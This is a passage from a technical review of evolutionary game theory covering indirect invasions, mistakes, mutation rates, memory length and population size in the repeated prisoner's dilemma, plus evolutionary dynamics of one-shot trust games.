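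Tying with the resident strategy isn't enough to displace it. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, made a stronger argument that depends on different mutants being present at once. Suppose a TFT population contains a few players of tit for two tats, who defect only after two defections in a row. They tie with TFT until some STFT players appear. Against STFT, a TFT player earns 8.95 and a tit-for-two-tats player earns 17, so TFT declines relative to tit for two tats. Boyd and Lorberbaum concluded that their result cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about the evolution of reciprocity. Lorberbaum later extended the result to strategies that randomise.

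Neutral stability is a weaker requirement that allows ties. A strategy S is neutrally stable if, for every mutant M, either E(S,S) > E(M,S), or E(S,S) = E(M,S) and E(S,M) ≥ E(M,M). No single rare mutant can then do better than the residents. TFT and ALLD both meet this requirement at δ = 0.9, and so do infinitely many other strategies, with levels of cooperation from zero to 100%. We therefore can't use neutral stability to predict where a population will end up, or to distinguish a harmless neutral mutant from one that lets defectors in.

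Van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, separated the two cases by calling a strategy robust against indirect invasions if no chain of neutral mutants can give a later mutant an advantage. A population playing such a strategy may drift among strategies that tie with one another, but selection brings it back if it strays from them.

No strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma passes this test when δ is large enough. García and van Veelen's *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can give a second mutant an advantage. The result also holds for other repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict.

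For cooperative equilibria, van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, describe a general way to construct the first, neutral mutant. It uses the residents' automaton, with the transitions changed so that it responds to a defection as it would to cooperation. The mutant plays just like the residents while everyone follows the usual sequence of moves, but it never punishes anyone, so ALLD can exploit it. Applied to TFT or WSLS, this change produces ALLC. In the move from defection to cooperation, the neutral mutant instead adds a reward for cooperation that nobody has yet offered, as STFT does.

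Mutation may not find a route even if one provably exists. *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), an earlier version of the work, says that the right mutants could be rare in such a large strategy space, but reports that they were common enough in simulations. It also finds that there are generally routes towards both more and less cooperation.

A strategy can be a stable winner in a model with fewer strategies because the model leaves out the mutants that would displace it. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* finds two equilibria that persist when mutation is added, but attributes this stability partly to the restricted set of strategies.

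### When mistakes or complexity break the ties

The ties depend on players never making mistakes. If every move has a small chance of error, every sequence of moves occurs occasionally, and previously hidden differences between strategies start to affect payoffs. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), by Robert Boyd, shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable. It has to be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including those that only a mistake could produce. ALLD meets this condition, and so does a modified TFT whose players, after defecting by mistake, accept one retaliation without defecting in return.

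Mistakes can protect some cooperative strategies, but not ordinary TFT. If players make the wrong move 1% of the time, still with δ = 0.9, two TFT players earn only 18.3 each, because one mistake sets off a series of alternating defections. An ALLC player among them ends the series by forgiving and earns 19.5. Selection now favours ALLC, which was neutral without mistakes, and it spreads until it makes up 93% of the population. A defector would then earn about 28 while the residents earn about 20. Mistakes therefore speed up the move from TFT to defection.

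Mistakes also change the route from defection to cooperation. A lone STFT player among error-prone defectors returns their accidental cooperation and gets nothing for it, so it earns 0.11 per game while they earn 0.20. But when two STFT players meet, one accidental cooperation can start a long exchange of cooperation, and STFT earns more than ALLD once its share of the population exceeds 6.7%. With 100 players and β = 1, an STFT mutant's chance of taking over rises from 1% without mistakes to about 2.3% with them. ALLD is easier to replace even though it is evolutionarily stable under these conditions, because stability only guarantees that a mutant is at a disadvantage while it is very rare. In a small population, drift can make the mutant common enough to gain an advantage.

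*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* argues that the earlier non-existence results may be a technicality that depends on players who never make mistakes, which is implausible. It models mistakes by keeping every probability of cooperating between e and 1 − e. For small enough e, exactly three of the strategies that respond only to the previous round are stable: the error-prone versions of WSLS and ALLD, and a third that usually cooperates only after both players cooperated. So mistakes can remove the guarantee that neutral mutations lead away from every strategy, but both cooperation and defection remain possible outcomes.

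Complexity breaks ties differently, because the simpler of two strategies with equal payoffs wins. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) showed that the one-state automaton for ALLD is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy. STFT loses to ALLD among defectors because it needs two states, and TFT loses to the one-state ALLC among cooperators for the same reason. Penalizing extra states therefore makes it harder for a population to move from defection to cooperation and easier to move back.

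Van Veelen and García tested the size of this effect by subtracting a cost k for each state from the average payoff per round. In theory, ALLD is evolutionarily stable for every k above zero. In their simulations, though, populations with small costs still moved between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. As k fell towards zero, average cooperation rose towards its level without costs.

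There is no sudden change because a mutant with a tiny disadvantage can be almost as likely to take over as a neutral one. With 100 players and β = 1, an STFT mutant among defectors has a 1% chance of taking over when k = 0, 0.95% when k = 0.001 and 0.58% when k = 0.01. At k = 0.1, its chance falls to about one in 200,000.

### Simulations with automata of unlimited size

García and van Veelen (2018) simulated these movements with the evolving automata described earlier, whose number of states had no upper limit. Every run began with the one-state version of ALLD. In each generation, the program paired the players at random to play a repeated game with δ = 0.75. A Wright-Fisher process then produced the next generation, with each player's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its payoff. Each new player mutated with probability 1 in 10,000. The payoffs in each round were T = 4, R =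 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point each.

Average payoffs rose and fell repeatedly as populations moved between cooperation and defection. The payoff curves were smoother with 1,024 players than with 512, because chance matters less in a larger population.

Earlier simulations had produced such cycles. In 1987, Axelrod evolved strategies that remembered three rounds, with 20 players and at most 150 generations, and saw cooperation collapse and return. In 1993, David Fogel evolved automata with up to eight states and saw cooperation emerge, but most runs ended after only 200 generations, too soon to show whether it would last. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations ran for up to 90,000 generations and again produced cycles. A short run can easily end during a cooperative period, making it look as if the last strategy would prevail permanently.

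#### Testing for a Nash equilibrium

García and van Veelen wanted to know whether the strategies that became common were Nash equilibria. They couldn't compare each one with infinitely many alternatives, so they calculated the best possible reply to its automaton. Let V(i) be the most an opponent can expect to earn from now on when the automaton is in state i. Then

V(i) = max over a of [π(a, i) + δV(next state after a)],

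where a is the opponent's move and π(a, i) is the opponent's payoff in the current round. The program starts with V = 0 in every state and applies the equation repeatedly. Each pass reduces the largest remaining error by at least a factor of δ, so the values converge.

In the donation game at δ = 0.9, for example, the highest total an opponent can earn against TFT is V = 20 when TFT is about to cooperate and V = 17 when it is about to defect. TFT starts by cooperating and earns 20 against itself, so no strategy can do better against it. STFT starts by defecting and earns 0 against itself, while the best reply to it earns 17, so STFT isn't an equilibrium, even though it ties with ALLD among defectors.

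In large populations, nearly all the strategies that prevailed were Nash equilibria. The equilibrium test can classify only pure strategies, not mixtures, so the measured share of time at equilibria is a lower bound.

#### Counting indirect invasions

Transitions are harder to identify because new mutants constantly appear and disappear. García and van Veelen described a population by the smallest number of strategies that made up at least 90% of it. For example, they treated a population of 65% A, 30% B and 5% C as a mixture of A and B. They then tracked how this description changed over time. If a population left an equilibrium through one or more neutral mutants and an advantageous mutant followed, they counted the whole sequence as one indirect invasion.

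By this measure, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% with 1,000 players, according to results they cite from their 2016 paper. This fits the theory, because disadvantageous mutants spread less easily in larger populations. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) describes the same effect in a game between two populations. A mutant that earns 0.1 less than the residents can sometimes take over a small population, but in very large populations only neutral mutations can still lead away from the residents' strategy.

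The 90% rule could hide some indirect invasions in longer games. At δ = 0.95, for example, TFT can invade when only 5% of the defectors play STFT, and that population would still count as pure ALLD. At the δ of 0.75 used here, STFT must reach 26%, which is well above the cut-off.

Cycles can also arise without neutral drift. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the payoff of TFT players because their rule is more complicated, so ALLC replaces TFT through selection. In this model, one-way mutation between just two of the strategies ALLC, ALLD and TFT, whichever two they are, can be enough for lasting cycles, even if ALLD never mutates into TFT.

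### Does mutation matter more than sophistication?

The theorem of García and van Veelen covers every deterministic strategy, including those no computer could carry out, so greater sophistication can't end the cycles as long as players make no mistakes and complexity doesn't lower their payoffs. They also claim that exploration affects the level of cooperation more than sophistication does, but this doesn't follow from the theorem, because a population can cycle forever whether it cooperates nine-tenths of the time or one-tenth.

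Some evidence suggests that cooperation depends heavily on how sophisticated the available strategies are. As described earlier, pure reactive strategies couldn't sustain cooperation, but pure memory-one strategies, which include WSLS, could under strong selection. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) likewise found that both the mutation rate and memory could shift a population between cooperation and defection.

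When van Veelen and García simulated games that never end, penalizing sophisticated strategies by 0.1 per state reduced cooperation almost to zero, even though the rule for producing mutants stayed the same.

There is also good evidence on the other side. García and Traulsen changed which strategy was most common by changing only the mutation rule. Mutation may also protect existing cooperation, since *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* reports that mutation makes cooperative equilibria more robust against neutral invasions. One possible reason is that mutation keeps producing defectors, so ALLC is no longer neutral relative to TFT. At δ = 0.9, an ALLC player loses nine points more than a TFT player in each game against a defector, so even 1% defectors give TFT an advantage of 0.09 points per game.

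These results show that both factors can have large effects, but not which effect is larger. The two are also hard to separate, because a longer memory adds new strategies and so changes how often mutation produces each of the old ones. García and van Veelen's simulations can't show which matters more, because they had no limit on sophistication and used a single mutation scheme. A direct test would limit automata to two, four or eight states, combine each limit with several mutation rules, and run each combination for many cycles. If cooperation varied more between mutation rules than between limits, the result would support their claim, at least for the rules and limits tested.

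## Population size, mutation rate and memory

How long a population keeps defecting depends on how often mutation produces a suitable cooperative strategy and how likely each such mutant is to spread. How much the population cooperates overall also depends on how long cooperation lasts. If spells of cooperation average T₁ generations and spells of defection average T₂, the population cooperates about T₁/(T₁ + T₂) of the time.

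### How long a population waits

Suppose each of N players mutates with probability μ per generation. A fraction f of the mutants play a suitable strategy, and each of these has a probability ρ of taking over. The expected wait is then

1/(N·μ·f·ρ) generations.

A larger population produces more neutral mutants, but each takes over with probability 1/N, so the wait for one that takes over is 1/(μf), whatever the population size.

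The following figures are for the same eight pure strategies, with uniform mutation, b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9, β = 1 and μ = 0.0001. In a population of 100 defectors, it takes about 15,000 generations for a TFT mutant to appear that takes over directly. With 1,000 players it takes about 70,000 generations, and with 10,000 it practically never happens. STFT, which is neutral among defectors, takes about 70,000 generations to replace ALLD at every population size.

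The formula holds only when mutations are rare, so the apparent disadvantage of large populations in these figures may not extend to higher mutation rates. A neutral mutant that takes over a population of N players needs about N generations to do so. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.01, about 10,000 other mutants appear in that time, so many strategies are present at once and affect one another's payoffs.

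### How frequent mutation can favour cooperation

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, by Josef Tkadlec, Christian Hilbe and Martin Nowak, explains this effect with three strategies: ALLD, ALLC and generous tit for tat (GTFT). In the example below, GTFT players always cooperate after the other player cooperates and forgive 10% of defections, games last forever, and b = 1 and c = 0.7. The table gives the average payoff per round for the strategy on the left.

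| Strategy | Against ALLD | Against GTFT | Against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| GTFT | −0.07 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ALLC | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

GTFT earns more than ALLD only once it makes up about 26% of a population of the two. With 100 players and β = 10, a single GTFT mutant among ALLD players takes over about once in 220,000 attempts. In a GTFT population, an ALLC mutant takes over by drift once in 100 attempts, and ALLD then replaces ALLC almost every time. The population therefore defects more than 99.9% of the time if mutations are very rare. Tkadlec and colleagues proved that this share approaches 100% as the population grows, whatever the cost and the level of forgiveness.

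When between about 2.5% and 6% of updates are mutations, most players use GTFT and cooperation reaches about 90%. Frequent mutation helps because it keeps adding GTFT players to a population of defectors, so GTFT is more likely to reach the share it needs to spread. It also keeps adding defectors to a population of GTFT players. ALLC loses ten times as much to these defectors as GTFT does, so ALLC spreads less easily by drift.

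A further test supports the second explanation. When the researchers replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation prevailed even under very rare mutation. Mutations were now more likely to produce defectors, but defectors could no longer easily invade a cooperative population.

Raising the mutation rate can reduce cooperation. If every update is a mutation, the three strategies are equally common and players cooperate 57% of the time. If the rate is slightly lower, selection favours ALLD, because there are so many ALLC players to exploit. Among all reactive strategies, cooperation also drops at first as the rate falls, from 50% when every update is a mutation to almost zero. It then jumps close to 100% at a rate of around 0.1 and falls again at around 0.0001. The best rate for 100 players was about 0.01.

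Earlier work with rare mutations had found high cooperation only when b was more than twice c. With intermediate mutation rates, Tkadlec and colleagues found it even when b was slightly larger than c. Cooperation also rose, though less, when players occasionally used a random strategy in a game without passing it on. With the three strategies above and c = 0.7, this non-heritable variation never raised cooperation above 50%.

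### How mutation and turnover can favour defection

Iliopoulos and colleagues found that raising the mutation rate turned cooperative populations into defecting ones. They placed 1,024 players on a 32-by-32 grid with its opposite edges joined. At each update, every player made one move against each of its eight neighbours, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A fraction r of the players then died, and offspring of successful players took their places. The parents were neighbours of the dead player in one version and could come from anywhere on the grid in the other.

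A strategy had five probabilities, one for the first move and four for later moves. At birth, each probability had a chance μ of changing to a random number between 0 and 1. With r = 1%, the switch from mostly cooperation to mostly defection came at a μ of about 2.5% when parents were neighbours and about 1.5% when they could come from anywhere.

These results are closer to those of Tkadlec and colleagues than they seem. A mutation rate of 2.5% for each of five probabilities means that about 12% of offspring differ from their parent, and a rate of 1.5% means that about 7% do. In Tkadlec and colleagues' model, cooperation collapsed when around 10% of updates were mutations. The comparison is only rough, because mutations in their model replace whole strategies instead of changing single probabilities. Still, in both models, cooperation fails when too many players are mutants.

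Only Tkadlec and colleagues also found that cooperation fails when mutation is too rare. Mutants were fairly common in the grid model even at a μ of 0.1%, which gives about five per 1,000 births. The grid model's payoffs also favored cooperation more. Exploiting a cooperator earned 2 points more than mutual cooperation, which earned 2 more than mutual defection. In the GTFT example, these differences are 0.7 and 0.3, so the temptation to defect is more than twice the gain from cooperating.

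Turnover on the grid ends relationships, so higher turnover works like a lower continuation probability. Two neighbours both survive an update with probability (1 − r)², so they play about 50 rounds on average when r = 1% but about five when r = 10%. Tkadlec and colleagues assumed endless games, so replacing players could not shorten them.

Iliopoulos and colleagues explain both effects by predictability. Players can use past moves only if they keep meeting the kinds of strategies they have adapted to. When the researchers abruptly changed the mutation rate during a run, the population soon switched between cooperation and defection, and it switched back when they reversed the change. At μ = 0.5%, populations starting from each of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies all ended up in the same cooperative region, even those that started with ALLD, which always defects.

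### Nowak's simulations of 289 games

Martin Nowak's *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, from August 2026, studies much larger populations. In each generation, every player chooses a random partner for an endless repeated game. Since others can choose the same player, each takes part in two games on average and adds up the payoffs. All players then update at the same time. With probability μ, a player adopts a new strategy. Otherwise the player picks a random role model and copies their strategy with probability

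1 / (1 + exp[−β(πᵣ − πₚ)/2]),

where πᵣ is the role model's total payoff and πₚ is the player's own. With β = 10, players copy a role model with the same payoff half the time and one who earned 0.2 more 73% of the time.

Tkadlec and colleagues made every player face every other, which limited them to 200 players. Nowak simulated only about one game per player and could therefore study up to 100,000 players. Increasing the number of partners from one to 100 hardly changed the results.

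The new strategies can come from anywhere in the strategy space, but are biased towards its edges. Each probability of cooperating is 0.0001 in a third of cases, 0.9999 in another third, and a random number between these values in the rest. A strategy with one round of memory has four such probabilities, so one mutant in 81 is an almost pure TFT player. If all four were uniformly random between 0 and 1, only one mutant in 100 million would be within 0.01 of TFT on all four. With the bias, an almost pure TFT mutant appears about every eight generations in a population of 1,000 with μ = 0.01, and about every 8,100 generations in a population of 100 with μ = 0.0001.

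In Nowak's games, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets u and the defector gets 1 + v. u and v can each be any whole number from −8 to 8, which gives 17² = 289 games. They include prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games, stag hunts and harmony games, in which a player scores more by cooperating whatever the other player does. The pair scores most by always cooperating if u + v is below 1, and by taking turns, with one cooperating while the other defects, if it is above 1.

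Each run started with random strategies and lasted a million generations, with β = 10.

| Population | One round of memory | Two rounds of memory |
|---|---|---|
| N = 100, μ = 0.0001 | Maximum payoff in many stag hunts and in harmony games with u + v < 1, but low payoffs in many prisoner's dilemmas, especially donation games | Similar, but better in snowdrift games |
| N = 1,000, μ = 0.01 | Maximum payoff in all prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and harmony games, but not in most snowdrift games | Maximum payoff in all 289 games, averaged over ten runs |

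The two rows differ in both population size and mutation rate. With one round of memory, raising only the mutation rate to 0.01 helped populations of 100 somewhat. Also increasing the population size to 1,000 helped much more.

Nowak also compared probabilistic strategies with almost deterministic ones, whose probabilities were all 0.0001 or 0.9999. With one round of memory, there are only 16 almost deterministic strategies, and populations of 1,000 using them reached the maximum payoff in only some stag hunts and harmony games. With two rounds, there are 65,536, and populations reached the maximum in every game. Randomising was therefore important only with one round of memory. The bias towards the edges was important in both cases, because populations stayed below the maximum payoff in many games when mutants were uniformly random.

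### How long cooperation and defection last

The 289 games, like Stewart and Plotkin's runs from random strategies, don't directly test whether a population can escape from defection. A second set of simulations provides better evidence. Nowak followed populations through a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.95, in which mutual cooperation yields only 0.05 more than mutual defection. A cooperative spell began when cooperation rose above 90% and ended when it fell below 70%. A defecting spell began when cooperation fell below 10% and ended when it rose above 30%. The gaps between these limits kept small fluctuations from counting as new spells.

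With β = 10 and very rare mutation, spells of defection lasted about 270,000 generations in populations of 100 and 80,000 in populations of 1,000. At a mutation rate of about 0.005, they lasted only a few hundred generations. The spells are longer when mutations are rare because the population has to wait longer for TFT-like mutants to appear.

The effect of mutation rate on cooperation depended on population size. With 100 players, raising the rate only shortened spells of cooperation. With 1,000 players, these spells lasted about 20,000 generations when mutation was very rare and about 50,000 at a rate of 0.0003, but became shorter at much higher rates.

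Nowak considers this difference a central reason why large populations cooperate more. More mutation shortens defection in both large and small populations, so the difference does help explain why large ones do better. Within the large population, however, faster escape from defection matters more than longer cooperation. More mutation made cooperative spells at most 2.5 times as long, but it cut defecting spells to less than a hundredth of their length.

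Cooperation usually ended because players became too lenient. In this game, GTFT players can resist defectors only if they forgive at most 5% of defections (1 − c/b). Forgiveness can drift above this limit, but mutation slows the drift by introducing defectors.

Suppose 1% of players always defect and the rest forgive 5% of defections. A mutant who forgives 10% loses an extra 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.000475 per round on average. If we ignore mistakes, treat this loss as constant and set β = 10, the mutant's chance of taking over is 78% of a neutral mutant's in a population of 100, but only 4% in a population of 1,000. A steady supply of defectors therefore protects cooperation much better in the larger population.

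Selection can also be too strong for cooperation to evolve easily. With β = 100, populations of 1,000 cooperated more than 90% of the time at mutation rates from about 0.0003 to 0.04. At β = 10,000, this range was much narrower, and populations of 100 never cooperated more than about 15% of the time. When selection is this strong, the first reciprocators rarely survive long enough among defectors to become common.

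With c = 0.99 and a constant ten new mutants per generation, Nowak varied the population size. Cooperation failed in populations below about 2,500 and reached about 91% in populations of 100,000. Tkadlec and colleagues proved that large populations end up defecting, but their proof applies when mutations are so rare that each GTFT mutant has to take over alone, which becomes exponentially less likely as the population grows. Whether a large population helps cooperation therefore depends on whether enough mutants are present together.

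### The Hold-trap

Even a large population with many mutants can fail to reach the maximum payoff. In Nowak's simulations of the snowdrift game, most populations whose players remembered one round never reached it because of what he calls the "Hold-trap".

In the game with u = 2 and v = 5, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 6. The best average is therefore 4 each, which players get if one cooperates and the other defects in every round, and each takes both roles equally often. The table lists the probability that each of three strategies cooperates after each outcome. All players make rare mistakes.

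| Strategy | After both cooperated | After own C, other's D | After own D, other's C | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAP | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HOLD | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Greedy HOLD | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

SWAP players exchange roles after every round. HOLD players keep their roles until one of them makes a mistake, and then toss coins until they have different roles again. Greedy HOLD players also keep their roles, but after two matching moves they defect and wait for the other player to give in. The next table gives average payoffs per round when mistakes are very rare.

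| Strategy | Against SWAP | Against HOLD | Against greedy HOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAP | 4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| HOLD | 1.7 | 4 | 2 |
| Greedy HOLD | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The population enters the trap in three steps:

1. In a population of random strategies, HOLD averages about 2.56 and SWAP about 2.28, so HOLD has a head start. It makes a different move from its opponent in 59% of rounds, compared with 51% for SWAP, and such rounds are worth more on average in this game.
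2. Greedy HOLD then invades HOLD. A HOLD player soon gives in and takes the role worth 2, which leaves the greedy player with 6. HOLD players earn only 4 from one another.
3. Once everyone is greedy, nobody gives in on purpose. Two players defect until one cooperates by mistake, and then keep their different roles until the next mistake. They spend about half their time in mutual defection and average only 2.

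A SWAP mutant in this population earns 0.7. It cooperates about once every three rounds, and the greedy player defects each time. SWAP would earn more than greedy HOLD only if it made up more than 40% of the population. HOLD can't restore the better outcome either, because greedy HOLD does better whenever HOLD becomes common.

Populations that Nowak started with SWAP strategies kept the maximum payoff in every snowdrift game. So a good and stable strategy exists with one round of memory, but evolution from random strategies doesn't find it. The trap also occurs when the lone cooperator has the better role, but players then wait in mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. It disappears when both roles have the same payoff, because players then gain nothing from being greedy.

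With two rounds of memory, many versions of HOLD and SWAP are both stable and efficient, and the populations always reached the maximum payoff. In games where taking turns is best, they generally reached it by alternating and correcting their mistakes. Nowak reports where these populations ended up but not which mutants led them there. The extra memory may let populations escape greedy HOLD or keep them from reaching it.

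### Finding good strategies with longer memories

A longer memory clearly makes new cooperative strategies possible. Consider deterministic players who cooperate until their moves differ, defect for k rounds, and then cooperate again. Defecting once gains c but costs k rounds of mutual cooperation worth b − c each. It doesn't pay if k(b − c) ≥ c, or

b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k.

With k = 1, this is the condition already given for WSLS, b ≥ 2c. With k = 5, b/c can be as low as 1.2, but the players have to remember five rounds. Tkadlec and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether evolution would find such strategies.

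Players who randomise can sustain cooperation without a long memory, because GTFT can do so whenever b > c. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) examined what more memory adds for players who respond only to the other player's last n moves. They looked for "partner" strategies, which form a Nash equilibrium and are never the first to defect.

To test for this equilibrium, it's enough to check deterministic opponents that respond only to their own last n moves, because an opponent gains nothing by looking at anything else when the player looks only at those moves. With two rounds of memory there are 16 such opponents, and in the donation game only two of them matter, one that always defects and one that alternates between cooperation and defection.

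Let q be the average of the probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and then defects, and after the opponent defects and then cooperates. Over two rounds, an alternating opponent loses c once and gets an expected benefit of 2qb. Alternating earns no more than mutual cooperation if 2qb − c ≤ 2(b − c), which means q ≤ 1 − c/(2b). With b = 3 and c = 1, a partner can cooperate with an average probability of up to 5/6 after one defection in two rounds, and with a probability of up to 2/3 after two.

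Glynatsi and colleagues proved that partners exist for every memory length, even among players who only count how often the other player cooperated. To be partners, such players must lower their maximum probability of cooperating by c/(nb) for each defection they remember.

They then ran simulations starting from ALLD, with 100 players, rare mutations, b = 1 and c = 0.5. More memory noticeably raised cooperation when players could respond to the order of moves, but made almost no difference when they could only count them. Both sets of strategies include some that sustain cooperation, so the existence of such strategies can't explain the difference.

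The supply of partners doesn't fully explain it either. The researchers classed a strategy as a partner if it met the conditions above and cooperated at least 95% of the time after full cooperation. With one round of memory, 2.5% of random mutants are partners. With two rounds, 2.2% are partners if players respond to the order of moves and 1.9% if they only count cooperative moves. Partners become slightly rarer with longer memory even where cooperation rises, so they must spread more easily or last longer.

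Mutation can't try every strategy in a large strategy space. In a million generations, a population of 1,000 with μ = 0.01 produces about 10 million mutants. If they were all random deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory, each strategy would appear about 150 times. A population of 100 with μ = 0.0001 would produce only 10,000 mutants, enough to try at most 15% of the strategies. With three rounds of memory there are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, deterministic strategies, so neither population could try more than a tiny fraction. Evolution might still find cooperation if many of those strategies work well.

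Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, calculated how large b/c must be for players to cooperate more than half the time under rare mutation and very weak selection. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, games never end and players make no mistakes, the threshold is 5 for deterministic reactive strategies and about 2.2 for deterministic memory-one strategies. Longer memories lower the threshold further when another round is likely, but shorter memories do better when games are brief.

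Sun and colleagues also found that deterministic strategies generally favour cooperation more than probabilistic ones, but Nowak found the opposite with one round of memory. Under very weak selection, the population drifts almost freely through all available strategies, so the threshold mainly reflects what they do on average. It doesn't show whether strong selection can find and keep a rare strategy that works especially well.

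On the grid used by Iliopoulos and colleagues, populations with longer memories stayed cooperative with more mutations per offspring. This doesn't prove that they tolerate more change in behaviour, because players with two rounds of memory had 21 probabilities instead of five, and a mutation has little effect if it changes a response that players rarely use.

### Small steps and the instability of cooperation

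Mutants in Nowak's simulations can have any strategy, regardless of their parents' strategies. The simulations therefore don't show that evolution can reach cooperation in small steps, which Stewart and Plotkin found harder. Balabanova and colleagues study the opposite extreme, adaptive dynamics, in which mutations are infinitesimally small. One could test how much large jumps matter by repeating Nowak's simulations with the same population sizes and mutation rates, but letting each mutation change a probability by no more than 0.01.

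García and van Veelen proved that populations can leave any equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation can always break down, but they didn't establish how often this happens. Nowak's results are also consistent with this theorem, since cooperation could still collapse and return even in his most cooperative populations. A population that cooperates for 50,000 generations and then defects for a few hundred is unstable in the theorem's sense, even though it cooperates more than 99% of the time.

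The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these simulations either, because it assumes that players make no mistakes, and Nowak's players always have at least a 0.01% chance of making either move. Mutants were also much rarer in García and van Veelen's own simulations, which had roughly one mutant every ten generations in a population of about 1,000, while Nowak's populations of the same size had ten per generation.

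## Why trust is hard to start in a single trust game

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose between the same moves, so one successful mutant strategy can spread through the whole population. A trust game needs separate strategies for investors and trustees. Investors copy successful investors and trustees copy successful trustees, but a strategy's success in one role depends on what players in the other role do. In the games below, an investor and a trustee meet only once, so neither can respond to what the other did before.

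### The two-thirds threshold

With the amounts used earlier, an investor's $10 triples to $30. A trustworthy trustee returns half of that, and an untrustworthy one returns nothing. If a share y of trustees are trustworthy, an investor who invests gets back 15y dollars on average, while one who keeps the money has $10. So investing is better on average only if more than two-thirds of trustees are trustworthy.

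If investing multiplies the money by u and trustworthy trustees return a fraction r, the threshold is 1/(ur). Returning a larger fraction lowers the threshold but costs trustworthy trustees more. For example, if they returned two-thirds, the threshold would fall to a half, but each would give up $20 instead of $15.

If a share x of investors hand over the money, being trustworthy costs a trustee 15x dollars on average. That is $15 when everyone invests and $1.50 when one investor in ten does. When no one invests, being trustworthy costs nothing, so selection neither favors nor opposes it.

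### How trust rises and collapses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices*, give equations for large populations in which any investor can meet any trustee. With $10 as the unit of payoff, they become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1.5y − 1)

dy/dt = −1.5x · y(1 − y).

The population can be plotted as a point in a square, where the share of trustworthy trustees increases from left to right and the share of investors who invest increases from bottom to top. Every point on the bottom edge is a resting point, because nobody invests there and trustees have nothing to gain or lose. If a few investors then start investing, they do worse than the others and disappear when fewer than two-thirds of trustees are trustworthy, but they do better and investing spreads when the share is higher.

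As soon as anyone invests, untrustworthy trustees earn more than trustworthy ones, so trustworthy trustees become rarer and the population moves left. Investing rises until the population reaches the two-thirds mark, then falls. The path arches from the right of the bottom edge and comes down further left.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that y²(1 − y)(1 − x)³ stays constant along each arch. This gives the height of the arch and where it ends, if almost nobody invests at first:

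| Trustworthy trustees at the start | Highest share of investors who invest | Trustworthy trustees at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 51% |
| 90% | 18% | 35% |
| 95% | 33% | 24% |
| 99% | 60% | 10% |

The more trustworthy the trustees are at the start, the more investing spreads and the less trustworthiness survives.

In a finite population, drift can bring trustworthiness back. If 35 of 100 trustees are trustworthy and nobody invests, the chance that their number reaches 67 before falling to zero is 35/67, or 52%. If only one is trustworthy, the chance is 1 in 67. Once 67 are trustworthy, investing can spread again. This kind of indirect invasion also occurs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

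The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no neutral edge like this, because selection opposes cooperation no matter how many cooperators there are. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, β = 1 and 100 players, a lone cooperator's chance of reaching 67 copies is less than one in 10²⁸. Trust is much easier to start than one-shot cooperation, but it doesn't last, because untrustworthy trustees do better as soon as investing spreads.

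The next table shows the cycle for 100 investors and 100 trustees, with β = 1 and mutations that are very rare and equally likely in both roles. Payoffs are again in units of $10.

| Investors | Trustees | Next step in the cycle | Mutant's chance of taking over | Share of time in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | Untrustworthy | Trustees become trustworthy | 1% | 95% |
| Keep the money | Trustworthy | Investors start investing | 39% | 2.4% |
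| Invest | Trustworthy | Trustees become untrustworthy | 78% | 1.2% |
| Invest | Untrustworthy | Investors stop investing | 63% | 1.5% |

### One population or two

Many models use a single population in which everyone plays both investor and trustee. A strategy then has a part for each role, and one mutation can change both parts. With separate populations of investors and trustees, a mutation can change behavior in only one role.

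Lim, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters*, compares the two approaches. Investors can hand over any of 11 fractions of their money, from nothing to all of it, and trustees can return any of 11 fractions of what they receive, which makes 121 combinations. In a single population, one mutation can lead from any combination to any of the other 120. With separate populations, it can lead to only 20 others. (Lim's formula gives 21 because it also counts the current combination.)

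The extra mutations include a direct jump from no trust to full trust, but this doesn't help in the game with two choices per role. If each player's payoffs from the two roles are added together, two players who invest and are trustworthy get 3 each, and two who do neither get 1 each. When the two kinds meet, the trusting player gets 0 and the other gets 4. These are the payoffs García and van Veelen used for the prisoner's dilemma, so selection opposes the direct jump however common the trusting players become.

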